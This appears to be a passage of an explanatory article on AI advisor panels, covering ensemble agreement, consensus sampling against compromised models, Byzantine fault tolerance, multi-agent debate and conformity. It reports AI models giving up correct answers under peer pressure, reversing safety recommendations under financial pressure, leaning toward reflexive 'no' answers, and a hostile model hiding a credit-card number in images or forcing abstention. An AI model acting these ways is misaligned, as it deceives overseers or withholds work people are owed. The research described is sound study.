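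A veto can therefore prevent a hasty decision as well as a good one. The operator might do better to wait a day for a more accurate forecast, and two advisors that must agree may be more likely to wait. In the experiment, however, it helped that everyone gained from waiting and that members under unanimity could expect an equal share of the result. At the reservoir, waiting a day might spare the supply advisor a needless release but expose the town to most of the risk.

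The risk of waiting was also low enough to be worth taking. If the chance of the game ending had been above one-third, holding out for $48 would have been a mistake. The experiment did not test a risk that high, so it cannot show whether people with vetoes act quickly when delay is dangerous.

### Opposition without a veto

Management researchers have tested ways to build disagreement into group discussion. In devil's advocacy, one part of a group prepares a plan and another part criticizes it. In dialectical inquiry, the second part argues for a rival plan that starts from opposite assumptions. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared both methods with ordinary consensus discussion in groups of business students working on a case. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus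 did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's unchallenged plan. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. An operator who can add only one advisor therefore has better evidence for choosing a critic, which also does not need a full plan of its own.

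In both methods, the improvement comes from making people defend their assumptions, and a critic can do that without the power to block a decision. An operator could therefore ask the supply advisor to criticize the flood advisor's plan and then decide alone, much as the executive at Thomson Reuters does. The students' lower satisfaction matters little for AI advisors, but it could matter for the people who carry out the plan. A water agency whose preferred release was harshly criticized may be slower to carry out the final decision.

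### What decides between synthesis and stalemate

The plan for winter space and spring refilling shows that the effect of having to agree depends heavily on the conditions. In each row of the table, each advisor has a veto and proposes the best plan that both would accept.

| Current plan | Conditions | Points now (flood, supply) | Points after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both questions | One vote on a package | 7, 7 | 10, 10 |
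| Halfway on both questions | A separate vote on each question | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Halfway on both questions | Package vote, but both advisors value winter space at 10 and the refill date at 4 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Flood advisor has its way on both | Package vote | 14, 0 | 14, 0 |
| Flood advisor has its way on both | Package vote, and each advisor counts the other's points at half value | 14, 0 | 10, 10 |

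Having several issues helps only if the advisors rank them differently. When both care most about winter space, one can gain points only at the other's expense, and no package can change that. Before adding a veto, a designer can check whether the advisors' priorities differ by asking each to score a range of complete plans.

The fourth row shows a weakness that most of the experiments don't, because their participants usually earned little or nothing if they failed to agree, so almost any deal was better than none. A reservoir already has a plan in force, which may suit one advisor very well. A better fallback gives an advisor more power to demand concessions, which fits the finding by Mannix and colleagues that individual profits rose as people's fallback options improved. If the fallback is good enough, no concession would win the advisor's approval.

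Concern for the other side can break that deadlock. The flood advisor loses 4 points from the trade and the supply advisor gains 10, so the flood advisor approves if it counts each of the other's points as more than 0.4 of its own. But a supply advisor using the same weight would approve a plan that took 4 points from it and gave the flood advisor 10. The more each advisor counts the other's gains, the less its veto protects the interest it was meant to defend. If each counts the other's points as equal to its own, they have the same goal, and the second veto is useful only for catching mistakes.

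Voting on packages does not weaken the protection in this way, because each advisor can still reject any plan that leaves it worse off. But some urgent decisions have no second issue to trade. If a storm is due tonight and the only question is whether to open the gates, the advisors can reach a deal only if the operator lets them include something that happens later, such as an earlier refill in spring.

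## What does disagreement between machine-learning models tell us?

People who bargain over a plan usually disagree because they want different things, whereas machine-learning models that answer the same exam question have the same target. If the models' answers differ, at least one is wrong. Engineers use such disagreement as a warning. They put a question to several models, called an ensemble, and accept the answer only if the models agree. Otherwise, the system abstains, meaning it gives no answer.

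### Right answers coincide

Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 36 percent of questions and both are wrong on 16 percent. If every question has ten equally likely wrong answers, two wrong models pick the same one a tenth of the time, or on 1.6 percent of all questions. When the models agree, they are therefore right about 96 percent of the time (36/37.6).

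Agreement between models is stronger evidence when wrong models can give different answers. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer. If each model is independently right 60 percent of the time, they are right in only 69 percent of the cases where they agree (36/52). An advisor's vote on a proposed release is a yes-or-no answer, so two advisors with the same goal give the operator better evidence if they independently name the same release rate than if they both approve a rate somebody else proposed.

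### How often four models agree

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered every question once without seeing the others' work. The table compares a panel that always gives its most common answer with one that answers only when all four models agree. Coverage is the share of questions that the stricter panel answers. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of the first panel's correct answers that the stricter panel withholds.

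| Test | Accuracy, always answering | Coverage, unanimous only | Accuracy, unanimous only | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 12% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad qualifier) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 52% |
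| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 26% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 73% |

On MATH-500, requiring unanimity removed nearly all the errors and kept most of the answers. On harder tests, it lost many more answers. When the models split on an OlympiadBench problem, their most common answer was still right about half the time, but the unanimity rule discarded all of those answers. The perfect scores on AIME are based on only ten unanimous answers in 2024 and six in 2025.

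Two models agree more often than four do, but even two can disagree on most questions. Two of Liu's models gave different answers to 11 percent of the MATH-500 problems and 70 percent of the GPQA problems.

Agreement was also informative for computer code. Liu counted programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs for the same inputs. On 164 programming tasks, 95 percent of unanimous solutions passed further tests, compared with 53 percent when the models split.

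### The shared-error floor

Sometimes all the models give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the chance of this the shared-error floor, because no rule based on agreement can catch these errors. It depends on the models' average accuracy *a*, the correlation *ρ* between their errors, and the chance *s* that a model that gets a question wrong picks the most tempting wrong answer. For two models, Liu's formula reduces to:

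floor = *s*² × [(1 − *a*)² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)]

The bracketed term is the chance that both models are wrong, and *s*² is the chance that both then pick the most tempting wrong answer. If accuracy is 80 percent and *ρ* and *s* are both 0.5, both models are wrong on 12 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on at least 3 percent. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the floor rises to 12 percent.

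Liu measured a floor of zero on both AIME tests, 0.4 percent on MATH-500, 3 percent on GPQA and 14.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, where choosing from ten fixed options makes models more likely to give the same wrong answer. The floor is a share of all questions, and the four models rarely agreed on GPQA, so the 3 percent floor there meant that 6 of their 26 unanimous answers were wrong.

Liu examined those six. In two, the models were right, but the grading program had rejected the format of their answer. In a third, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. In a fourth, all of them linked a spectral line to its most familiar source in astronomy, which was not the expected answer. Correcting the two grading errors raises the accuracy of unanimous answers from 77 to 85 percent. The panel's overall score of 37 percent is also surprisingly low for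 models of this generation, so strict grading may have rejected other correct answers.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies does not eliminate shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

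*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better, a two-way choice like an approval vote. On one test, three leading judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two judges with 92 percent accuracy and that correlation would agree on about 94 percent of comparisons and be wrong in 5 percent of those agreements. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong in less than 1 percent of their agreements.

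The errors of leading judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models, but the smaller models were right 66 percent of the time. If a judge with 92 percent accuracy had to agree with one with 66 percent accuracy, about 5.5 percent of the agreed verdicts would still be wrong, and the pair would disagree on 35 percent of comparisons instead of 6 percent. A second advisor that makes different mistakes is therefore of little use unless it is also accurate.

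Larger panels also provide less independent evidence than their size suggests. Hossain and colleagues calculate that their main panel of ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a figure of 2 to 2.5 for nine judges from seven model families.

A vote can do worse than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Liu's panel did better on mathematics partly because those problems had no list of options to lead the models to the same wrong answer. Liu also accepts that a vote does not beat the strongest member when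 the models differ greatly in ability.

A designer may be able to find a well-matched pair by comparing what the models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program to measure how many patterns the texts of 38 models shared. On ten unrelated tests, the pairs with the fewest shared patterns scored about half as high on a measure of shared errors as the pairs with the most. Similarity in meaning between the texts made almost no difference. Across all pairs the association was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, so a designer would still need to test the chosen pair directly.

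### Unanimous and wrong

Asking one model several times is riskier than asking models from different families, because every answer comes from the same incomplete knowledge. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical system of this kind. The system samples eight answers from one small model. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and asks again, stopping when all eight match or after eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the first eight answers matched on 59 percent of questions, and 13.4 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set for specialists, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

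Right answers usually had near-unanimous support from the start, while wrong ones more often started from a split and gained agreement slowly. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4 percent for questions settled at once to 58.2 percent for those settled in the fourth round. Harder questions take longer to settle, which probably explains much of the increase. The instructions for later rounds also told the model to become more certain, which encourages agreement on wrong answers as well as right ones.

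Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to treat unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible red flag. The results on the specialist questions support this advice. On MedQA, though, immediate unanimity was more reliable than agreement reached after several rounds.

Wang and colleagues also challenged the unanimous answers by retrieving documents that argued against each one and asking the model again. Across three sets of questions, the model changed 14 to 26.5 percent of its wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of its right ones. Telling it to play devil's advocate without giving it any documents changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, so the evidence mattered more than the request to be critical.

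By itself, the challenge is a weak filter. In a version with neutral instructions, 12 percent of wrong MedQA answers and 3.6 percent of right ones changed. About one in three of the changed answers had been wrong, and 12 percent of the unchanged answers were wrong. The system did better when Wang and colleagues also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another. It then answered 55 percent of the unanimous questions and got 9 percent of those wrong.

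### Consensus sampling

Models can also agree by degrees. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the probability that each model gives to an output. They want to guard against harm that no inspection could find, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. Their algorithm takes *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. It repeats these steps up to *R* times:

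1. Pick a model at random and have it generate an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the *k* models would have generated that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and return the output with a probability equal to the result.

If no round returns an output, the system abstains. An output that only one model is likely to generate rarely passes the third step.

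Suppose two reservoir advisors can each recommend "release" or "hold", with *s* = 1 and *R* = 3. The first recommends a release with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If a round generates "release", the lower probability is 0.1 and the average is 0.5, so the algorithm returns it with probability 0.2. The same is true of "hold". Each round therefore has a 20 percent chance of returning something. Kalai and colleagues call this chance *Z*. It is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities for each output, added up over all outputs:

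*Z* = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

chance of abstaining = (1 − *Z*)^*R* = 0.8³ ≈ 51%

If the second advisor instead recommends a release with probability 0.8, *Z* is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the chance of abstaining falls to 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In any round, the chance of returning a given output equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign it, which cannot exceed the average among the *s* safest models. Running *R* rounds multiplies that chance by at most *R*. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one.

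The bound is useful only when safe models almost never do harm. A risk of one in a million becomes at most three in a million after three rounds. But in the first example, if "hold" is the unsafe output, the safer advisor recommends it 10 percent of the time, so the bound is 30 percent. The actual chance of getting "hold" is 24 percent, so the operator would do better to use the safer advisor alone. Raising *R* to 10 would reduce abstention to 11 percent, but the bound would rise to 100 percent and guarantee nothing.

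With two models, *s* can only be 1 or 2. When *s* is 1, a hostile model can force the system to abstain by assigning zero probability to everything the other model might generate, which makes *Z* zero. When *s* is 2, the algorithm never abstains and follows one of the models at random. Kalai and colleagues' algorithm can limit abstention when one model is hostile only if most of the models are safe and their outputs overlap, which requires at least three models.

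Overlap is often small. Two harmless language models may almost never write the same paragraph, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The method therefore works better for choosing between releasing and holding than for writing a release plan. In a test with 30 prompts and three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture, the algorithm never returned a tampered image. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts with one round and on none with four. However, the other two sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

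*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention by returning a well-supported candidate after *R* failed rounds. In simulations where a minority of models were compromised, the original algorithm abstained in 72 percent of cases and returned an output from a safe model in 20 percent. The new version never abstained and returned an output from a safe model in 83 percent. By subtraction, outputs from compromised models also rose, from about 8 percent of cases to 17 percent.

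### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually does. The programming newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property without ever doing anything good. A unanimity rule guarantees the safety property that no release goes ahead without both approvals, but not the liveness property that a needed release eventually goes ahead.

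deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a standard method from distributed computing, in which several machines must reach a common decision. To cope with *f* modules that may fail in any way, including by lying, the system needs 3*f* + 1 modules and acts once 2*f* + 1 of them agree. Coping with one faulty module therefore takes four modules and three matching votes. A pair with two vetoes copes with only one kind of failure. If one advisor wrongly approves everything, the other can still block a bad release, but if one wrongly rejects everything, the gates never move.

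At a dam, however, doing nothing can violate a safety property such as "the town never floods". Kalai and colleagues treat abstention as safe by definition, which makes sense for a program that generates pictures but not for one that operates a dam.

A guarantee that the system will eventually decide is also too weak before a storm. The operator needs a deadline, such as a decision within six hours. Missing it is a failure that occurs at a specific time, so the deadline is formally a safety property too. A designer who specifies it as one is less likely to sacrifice it for extra caution.

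### Where the comparison with advisors fails

When models with the same target disagree, at least one is wrong, though not always for lack of knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the largest common pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model's disagreement can identify wrong answers, but it did worse than chance for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy.

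Opposed advisors can disagree even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose 40 out of 100 proposals help both flood safety and water supply, 30 help only flood safety, and 30 help only supply. Each advisor misjudges the effect on its own goal 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. The table compares two flood advisors with an opposed pair.

| | Two flood advisors | One flood and one supply advisor |
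|---|---|---|
| Proposals both approve | 57 | 38 |
| Share of those that help both goals | 57% | 86% |
| Proposals on which they split | 18 | 56 |
| Share of splits that involve a mistake | 100% | 14% |

A split between the two flood advisors is a good reason to check the gauges. With the opposed pair, about 49 of the 56 splits come from the advisors' goals alone, so waiting for a clearer forecast would not resolve them.

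Joint approval from the opposed pair is better evidence that a proposal serves both goals, because each advisor checks something the other ignores. But the table assumes that the advisors' mistakes are independent, and advisors with opposed goals may still make the same mistake, as all four of Liu's models did when a textbook convention misled them.

The models in these studies were not given opposed goals, so the results do not show how far such goals would reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues varied the style of the prompt, asking some judges to rate both responses before choosing between them. On their main test, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Assigning a new goal is a bigger change than asking for a rating, but a designer should measure its effect on shared errors before relying on it.

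An operator can still use two opposed advisors as an ensemble by asking both the same factual question, such as how high the lake will be on Friday. That question has one right answer, but wrong answers can vary, so a large gap between the two estimates is a sign of error or uncertainty, however the advisors vote on the release.

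## What happens when language models must reach agreement?

The models in an ensemble answer independently, but when language models can discuss a question first, they usually agree within a round or two, often because one switches to another's answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions, where switching is sensible if the other answer is right. Only a few experiments give models conflicting goals, and in those a group can also fail to agree.

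### Seven rules for factual questions

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules on questions with known answers. Three agents discussed each question, all running on the same model, Meta's Llama 3, which first wrote a different expert persona for each. The agents therefore differed in supposed expertise but shared the goal of answering correctly.

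Under the three consensus rules, one agent proposed an answer, and the others took turns agreeing with the previous message or trying to improve on it. The discussion ended when enough agents agreed: more than 50 percent (majority), more than 66 percent (supermajority) or all of them (unanimity). Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, wrote a final answer each and then voted:

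- Simple voting gave each agent one vote.
- Ranked voting had each agent put the answers in order.
- Cumulative voting let each agent spread up to 25 points over the answers.
- Approval voting let each agent vote for as many answers as it liked.

A tie led to another round, with a limit of five rounds per discussion. The table shows scores for the smaller Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters. The voting average leaves out approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner. Scores are percentages of right answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with the right answer.

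| Test | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting average | Majority | Supermajority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 30.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| StrategyQA (multistep reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
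| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 27.8 | 29.3 | 28.2 |

On average, the consensus rules scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the three knowledge tests, but voting scored 13.2 points higher on the three reasoning tests. Two-thirds of the gap on reasoning comes from one test, MuSR. According to Kaesberg's thesis on the same experiments, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the small model had trouble following the instructions on MuSR under the consensus rules. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the MuSR gap disappeared, and consensus scored 60.9 against 59.6 for voting.

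Requiring all three agents to agree, instead of two, made no measurable difference to accuracy. Unanimity scored within 2.3 points of majority consensus on every test. Differences of that size are probably noise, because the majority and supermajority rules scored 3.5 points apart on StrategyQA even though two of three agents are enough for both.

Discussion did little to help the larger model. On MMLU, groups that needed unanimity scored 72.2 percent, while a single model reasoning step by step scored 75.5 percent. On hard mathematics problems, the groups that needed unanimity scored 20.7 percent, the single model scored 26.7 percent, and the voting groups averaged 12 percent.

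### Quick agreement

The third agent's approval mattered so little partly because the agent seldom withheld it for long. On MMLU, the small-model groups reached unanimity in the first round on 59.5 percent of questions and in the second on another 21.7 percent. Only 2.7 percent of discussions lasted until the fifth round. Unanimity took about 1.7 rounds on average, compared with 1.3 for majority consensus. The voting rules took 3.4, mainly because they required three rounds of discussion before a vote.

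The groups often agreed quickly even though the questions were not easy. They settled 81 percent of the questions within two rounds but got only 54 percent right overall, so they must have unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to at least a quarter of the questions within two rounds.

Agents showed the same readiness to agree in approval voting, where they tended to approve most of the answers. This produced so many ties that 59 percent of discussions ran to the fifth round. Advisors with a veto may also approve too readily, because saying "yes" or "no" to one proposal is the same kind of vote. An agent that must choose between several plans, by contrast, has to reveal which it thinks is better.

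Under the consensus rules, the first agent's answer also strongly influenced the discussion, since the others often tried to improve it instead of starting from scratch. Kaesberg and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 3.3 percent by making every agent draft its own answer before the discussion. Telling the agents to be more critical was less effective. In the thesis, it made their answers to StrategyQA more varied but raised average accuracy only from 58.3 to 59.4 percent.

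### Questions with no answer

SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage of text. Some can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response to those is to say so. The consensus rules did better than voting on these unanswerable questions, and stricter consensus did better still. But the consensus rules did so much worse on answerable questions that they scored 13 points lower than voting overall. The gap was just as large with the bigger model.

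Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the unanswerable questions often contain a tempting wrong answer. When one agent falls for it, others may then vote for it under a voting rule, whereas consensus requires several agents to accept the mistake in turn.

This is the closest these experiments come to a choice between acting and doing nothing, and the result resembles the effect of a second veto on good and bad releases. But it does not show that consensus improves judgement, because a group that became more inclined to say "no answer" for any reason would also do better on the unanswerable questions and worse on the others. Which rule scores higher overall depends on how many questions have answers, just as the value of a second approval depends on how many proposals are good.

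### Small and large models

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the better rule depended on the model. Groups of three agents answered 264 questions on Japanese law, judging whether a statement followed from given articles. Under the consensus rule, the agents tried to reach unanimity, but a two-thirds majority was enough at the turn limit, to prevent deadlock. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions.

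| Model | Best single-model method | Ranked voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |

Consensus performed better than voting with the two larger models but worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models find errors in each other's arguments, while smaller ones adopt whatever answer comes first.

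The evidence for a reversal is weak. Qwen3-8B's two-point gap amounts to about six questions, and nearly all of the gap for Llama 3.1 comes from one year's exam. Kaesberg and colleagues' knowledge tests show the opposite trend, with consensus leading voting by 2.8 points with the small Llama model and by only 0.7 with the large one. It is safer to conclude that a group's best decision rule can change when the model changes, and that the rule needs retesting after each upgrade.

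### Agreement that takes time and may not last

Agents that agree in one round may disagree in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. The correct answer is 13, so a system that acted on the first majority would have used the wrong answer.

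Their remedy is to act only when an agreement has lasted through further discussion. A reservoir operator could likewise ask both advisors to exchange reasons and then confirm their approval. However, longer discussions slightly lowered accuracy in the tests by both Kaesberg and Nguyen, whose agents strayed from the question or repeated one another's mistakes, so a single round of confirmation is easier to justify than many.

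Waiting for every agent also takes time. Ruan and colleagues measured groups made up of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | Rounds to agreement | Fastest model, per round | Slowest model, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.0 | 1.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| MMLU | 2.3 | 2.5 seconds | 45.0 seconds |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 4.1 | 5.8 seconds | 370.6 seconds |

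At these averages, a group that waits for its slowest member needs about 25 minutes for an AIME problem. Ruan and colleagues' system stops as soon as enough agents agree, which cut the average time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while keeping accuracy within 2.5 percent. The operator can't use that shortcut with two vetoes, because the slower advisor's approval is always necessary. A 25-minute wait would be short enough for most decisions about a dam, but repeated rejections would delay them more seriously.

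### Giving in

A model that changes its answer may have learned something or simply given in. Ruan and colleagues recorded models' answers before and after they saw each other's. On 90 attempts at AIME problems, the weak Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer 70 times, and its accuracy rose from 3 to 54 percent. The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 changed 10 answers, and its accuracy rose from 70 to 72 percent. On 100 general-knowledge questions, Llama changed 64 answers and DeepSeek changed one.

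A model that solves 3 percent of these problems alone probably couldn't check most of the solutions it adopted. Deferring was still a good policy, because its peers were usually right. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) makes a similar point, that agreeableness can help an agent adopt a correct answer. But a veto exists so that somebody can refuse, and if the supply advisor ran on the weaker model, the operator might learn little more from its approval than that the flood advisor had approved.

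Models also give up right answers for wrong ones. *Silent Dissent* (2026) cites experiments modelled on those of the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which everyone else in a group gives the same wrong answer. Language models often went along, especially when unsure. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), telling agents that correct answers would earn a reward did not appear to reduce the number of changes from right to wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that models did better correcting their own work alone than in unguided debate with copies of themselves. It attributes much of their conformity to training with human feedback, which can penalize confrontation and dissent.

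These studies may overstate social pressure, because models sometimes change their answers without any. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore compares three conditions: a model reconsiders alone, sees its peers' answers, or sees their reasoning as well. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) concludes that most of the conformity in peer-pressure tests appears even when there is no speaker to conform to. The cause makes little difference to the immediate risk for the reservoir's operator, because an advisor that drops its objection on a second reading can't be relied on to protect the water supply. But the cause does affect the choice of fix, since hiding the other advisor's opinion would not help a model that changes its answer unprompted.

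An agent that yields may keep its objection in some form. *Silent Dissent* examined models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while producing text, and found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise they had started from. Operators can't detect this kind of approval from the vote alone, but they might eventually be able to if they have access to the model's internals.

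### When the models' aims conflict

An agent can be right to give in on a factual question, but when two advisors have different goals, one that gives in has stopped doing its job. The opposite danger is that none of them ever gives in, as when de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's six evaluators rejected every design.

Fixed standards make deadlock easy to produce. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses deadlock against automated scams by giving three agents acceptance criteria that no compromise can satisfy, so they argue until an outside limit stops them.

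*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes how negotiations stall. Its agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to persuade a gatekeeper. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the gatekeeper's replies, but a fixed rule decided what it accepted, so charm and persistence could not change the result. In what the paper calls "polite loops", the agents respond to each rejection by making the same case in new words. In "compliance deadlocks", the gatekeeper demands something the agents are not allowed to do, so they politely decline and the conversation continues without progress.

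An advisor told to reject any plan that lowers the lake below a set level resembles this gatekeeper. An advisor told to "protect the water supply" has to judge each case, which leaves it more open to compromise and to persuasion. The choice between these instructions may affect the outcome as much as the voting rule does. No experiment has yet compared them directly at a given level of conflict, so this is a conjecture from separate studies.

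Counting agreements doesn't distinguish compromises from cases where one side gave in. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains models through negotiation between 25 pairs of opposed personas, uses another model to judge whether each pair has really agreed. The agreement must be mutual and name specific actions, which rules out postponed decisions, vague statements of principle, and a "fine, whatever" from one side. Splitting every issue down the middle would still pass, so these criteria don't test whether an agreement is integrative.

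### Ethical debates without a vote

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on conflicting values, a set of ten ethical debates in which the agents did not have to decide anything. Some agents served human interests, some put the environment or the economy first, and others pursued arbitrary goals. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row, and together they produced 1,029 comments.

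The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) describes two sets of debates. In one set, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models (listed as ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok). One sample question asked how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". In the other set, two openly available models tried to provoke other open models.

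The commercial models expressed a narrow range of views and rarely changed them; Llama was the most easily influenced of these models. The open models expressed a wider range of views and changed them often, mostly after comments by the provocateurs. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this variety improves safety, because one harmful position can't take over as easily.

Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. The provocateur was a person in one set and a pair of models in the other, which may explain the difference. The measure of a changed opinion combines a comment's meaning, weighted 0.4, with its complexity and emotional tone, weighted 0.3 each, so an agent that kept its position but became angrier and more long-winded could register as having changed its mind. The debates do suggest that models differ in how easily others can sway them, which matters when one advisor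 has to hold out against another, but they can't show whether either group would have reached a deal.

### Priorities that come with the model

An advisor's priorities can also come from its underlying model, not just its instructions. Tests on moral dilemmas in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) suggest that models from different providers follow different ethical philosophies. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) measured how firmly models hold to such priorities in business decisions. In one of the 20 scenarios, contamination at a food factory was legal but rising. The model could recommend that the factory keep producing and monitor the problem, or halt production and find the source.

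Without any pressure, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option that matched their developers' safety and ethical aims all 50 times in every scenario. Park then added a sentence about shareholder returns, a financial crisis or competition. GPT reversed its usual recommendation in 15 of 60 cases, and Claude did so in one. Neither model reversed in any case about physical safety or honesty. The models differed most where outsiders would bear the harm, with GPT reversing in seven of nine cases and Claude in one.

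In a second study, Park had a Llama model rank five groups with a stake in a decision, before and after the training that aligns it with its developer's aims. Before that training, the model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time and customers 8 percent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28 percent of the time and customers 42 percent. The ranking changed but was hardly more balanced. This is good evidence that training changes whose interests a model favours, but Park gave the task only to Llama, so the study doesn't show how GPT and Claude would rank the same groups.

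Two advisors built on one model start with the same priorities, so they may be less opposed than their instructions imply. A supply advisor might approve almost any release described as protecting lives, because its training on physical safety outweighs its assigned goal. The town would be safer from floods, but the second veto would do little to protect the summer water supply. Models from different vendors could disagree more, though some of the disagreement would reflect the vendors' choices and not the operator's. Park did not assign the models opposed goals, so the strength of this effect in real advisors is unknown.

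### A tilt toward doing nothing

Some models may also be biased toward inaction itself. Omission bias is the common tendency to judge harm from doing something more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did.

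The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of which action that meant. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, which is a contradiction. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, when the researchers used more realistic everyday dilemmas, both biases remained strong in the models but did not appear in the human participants.

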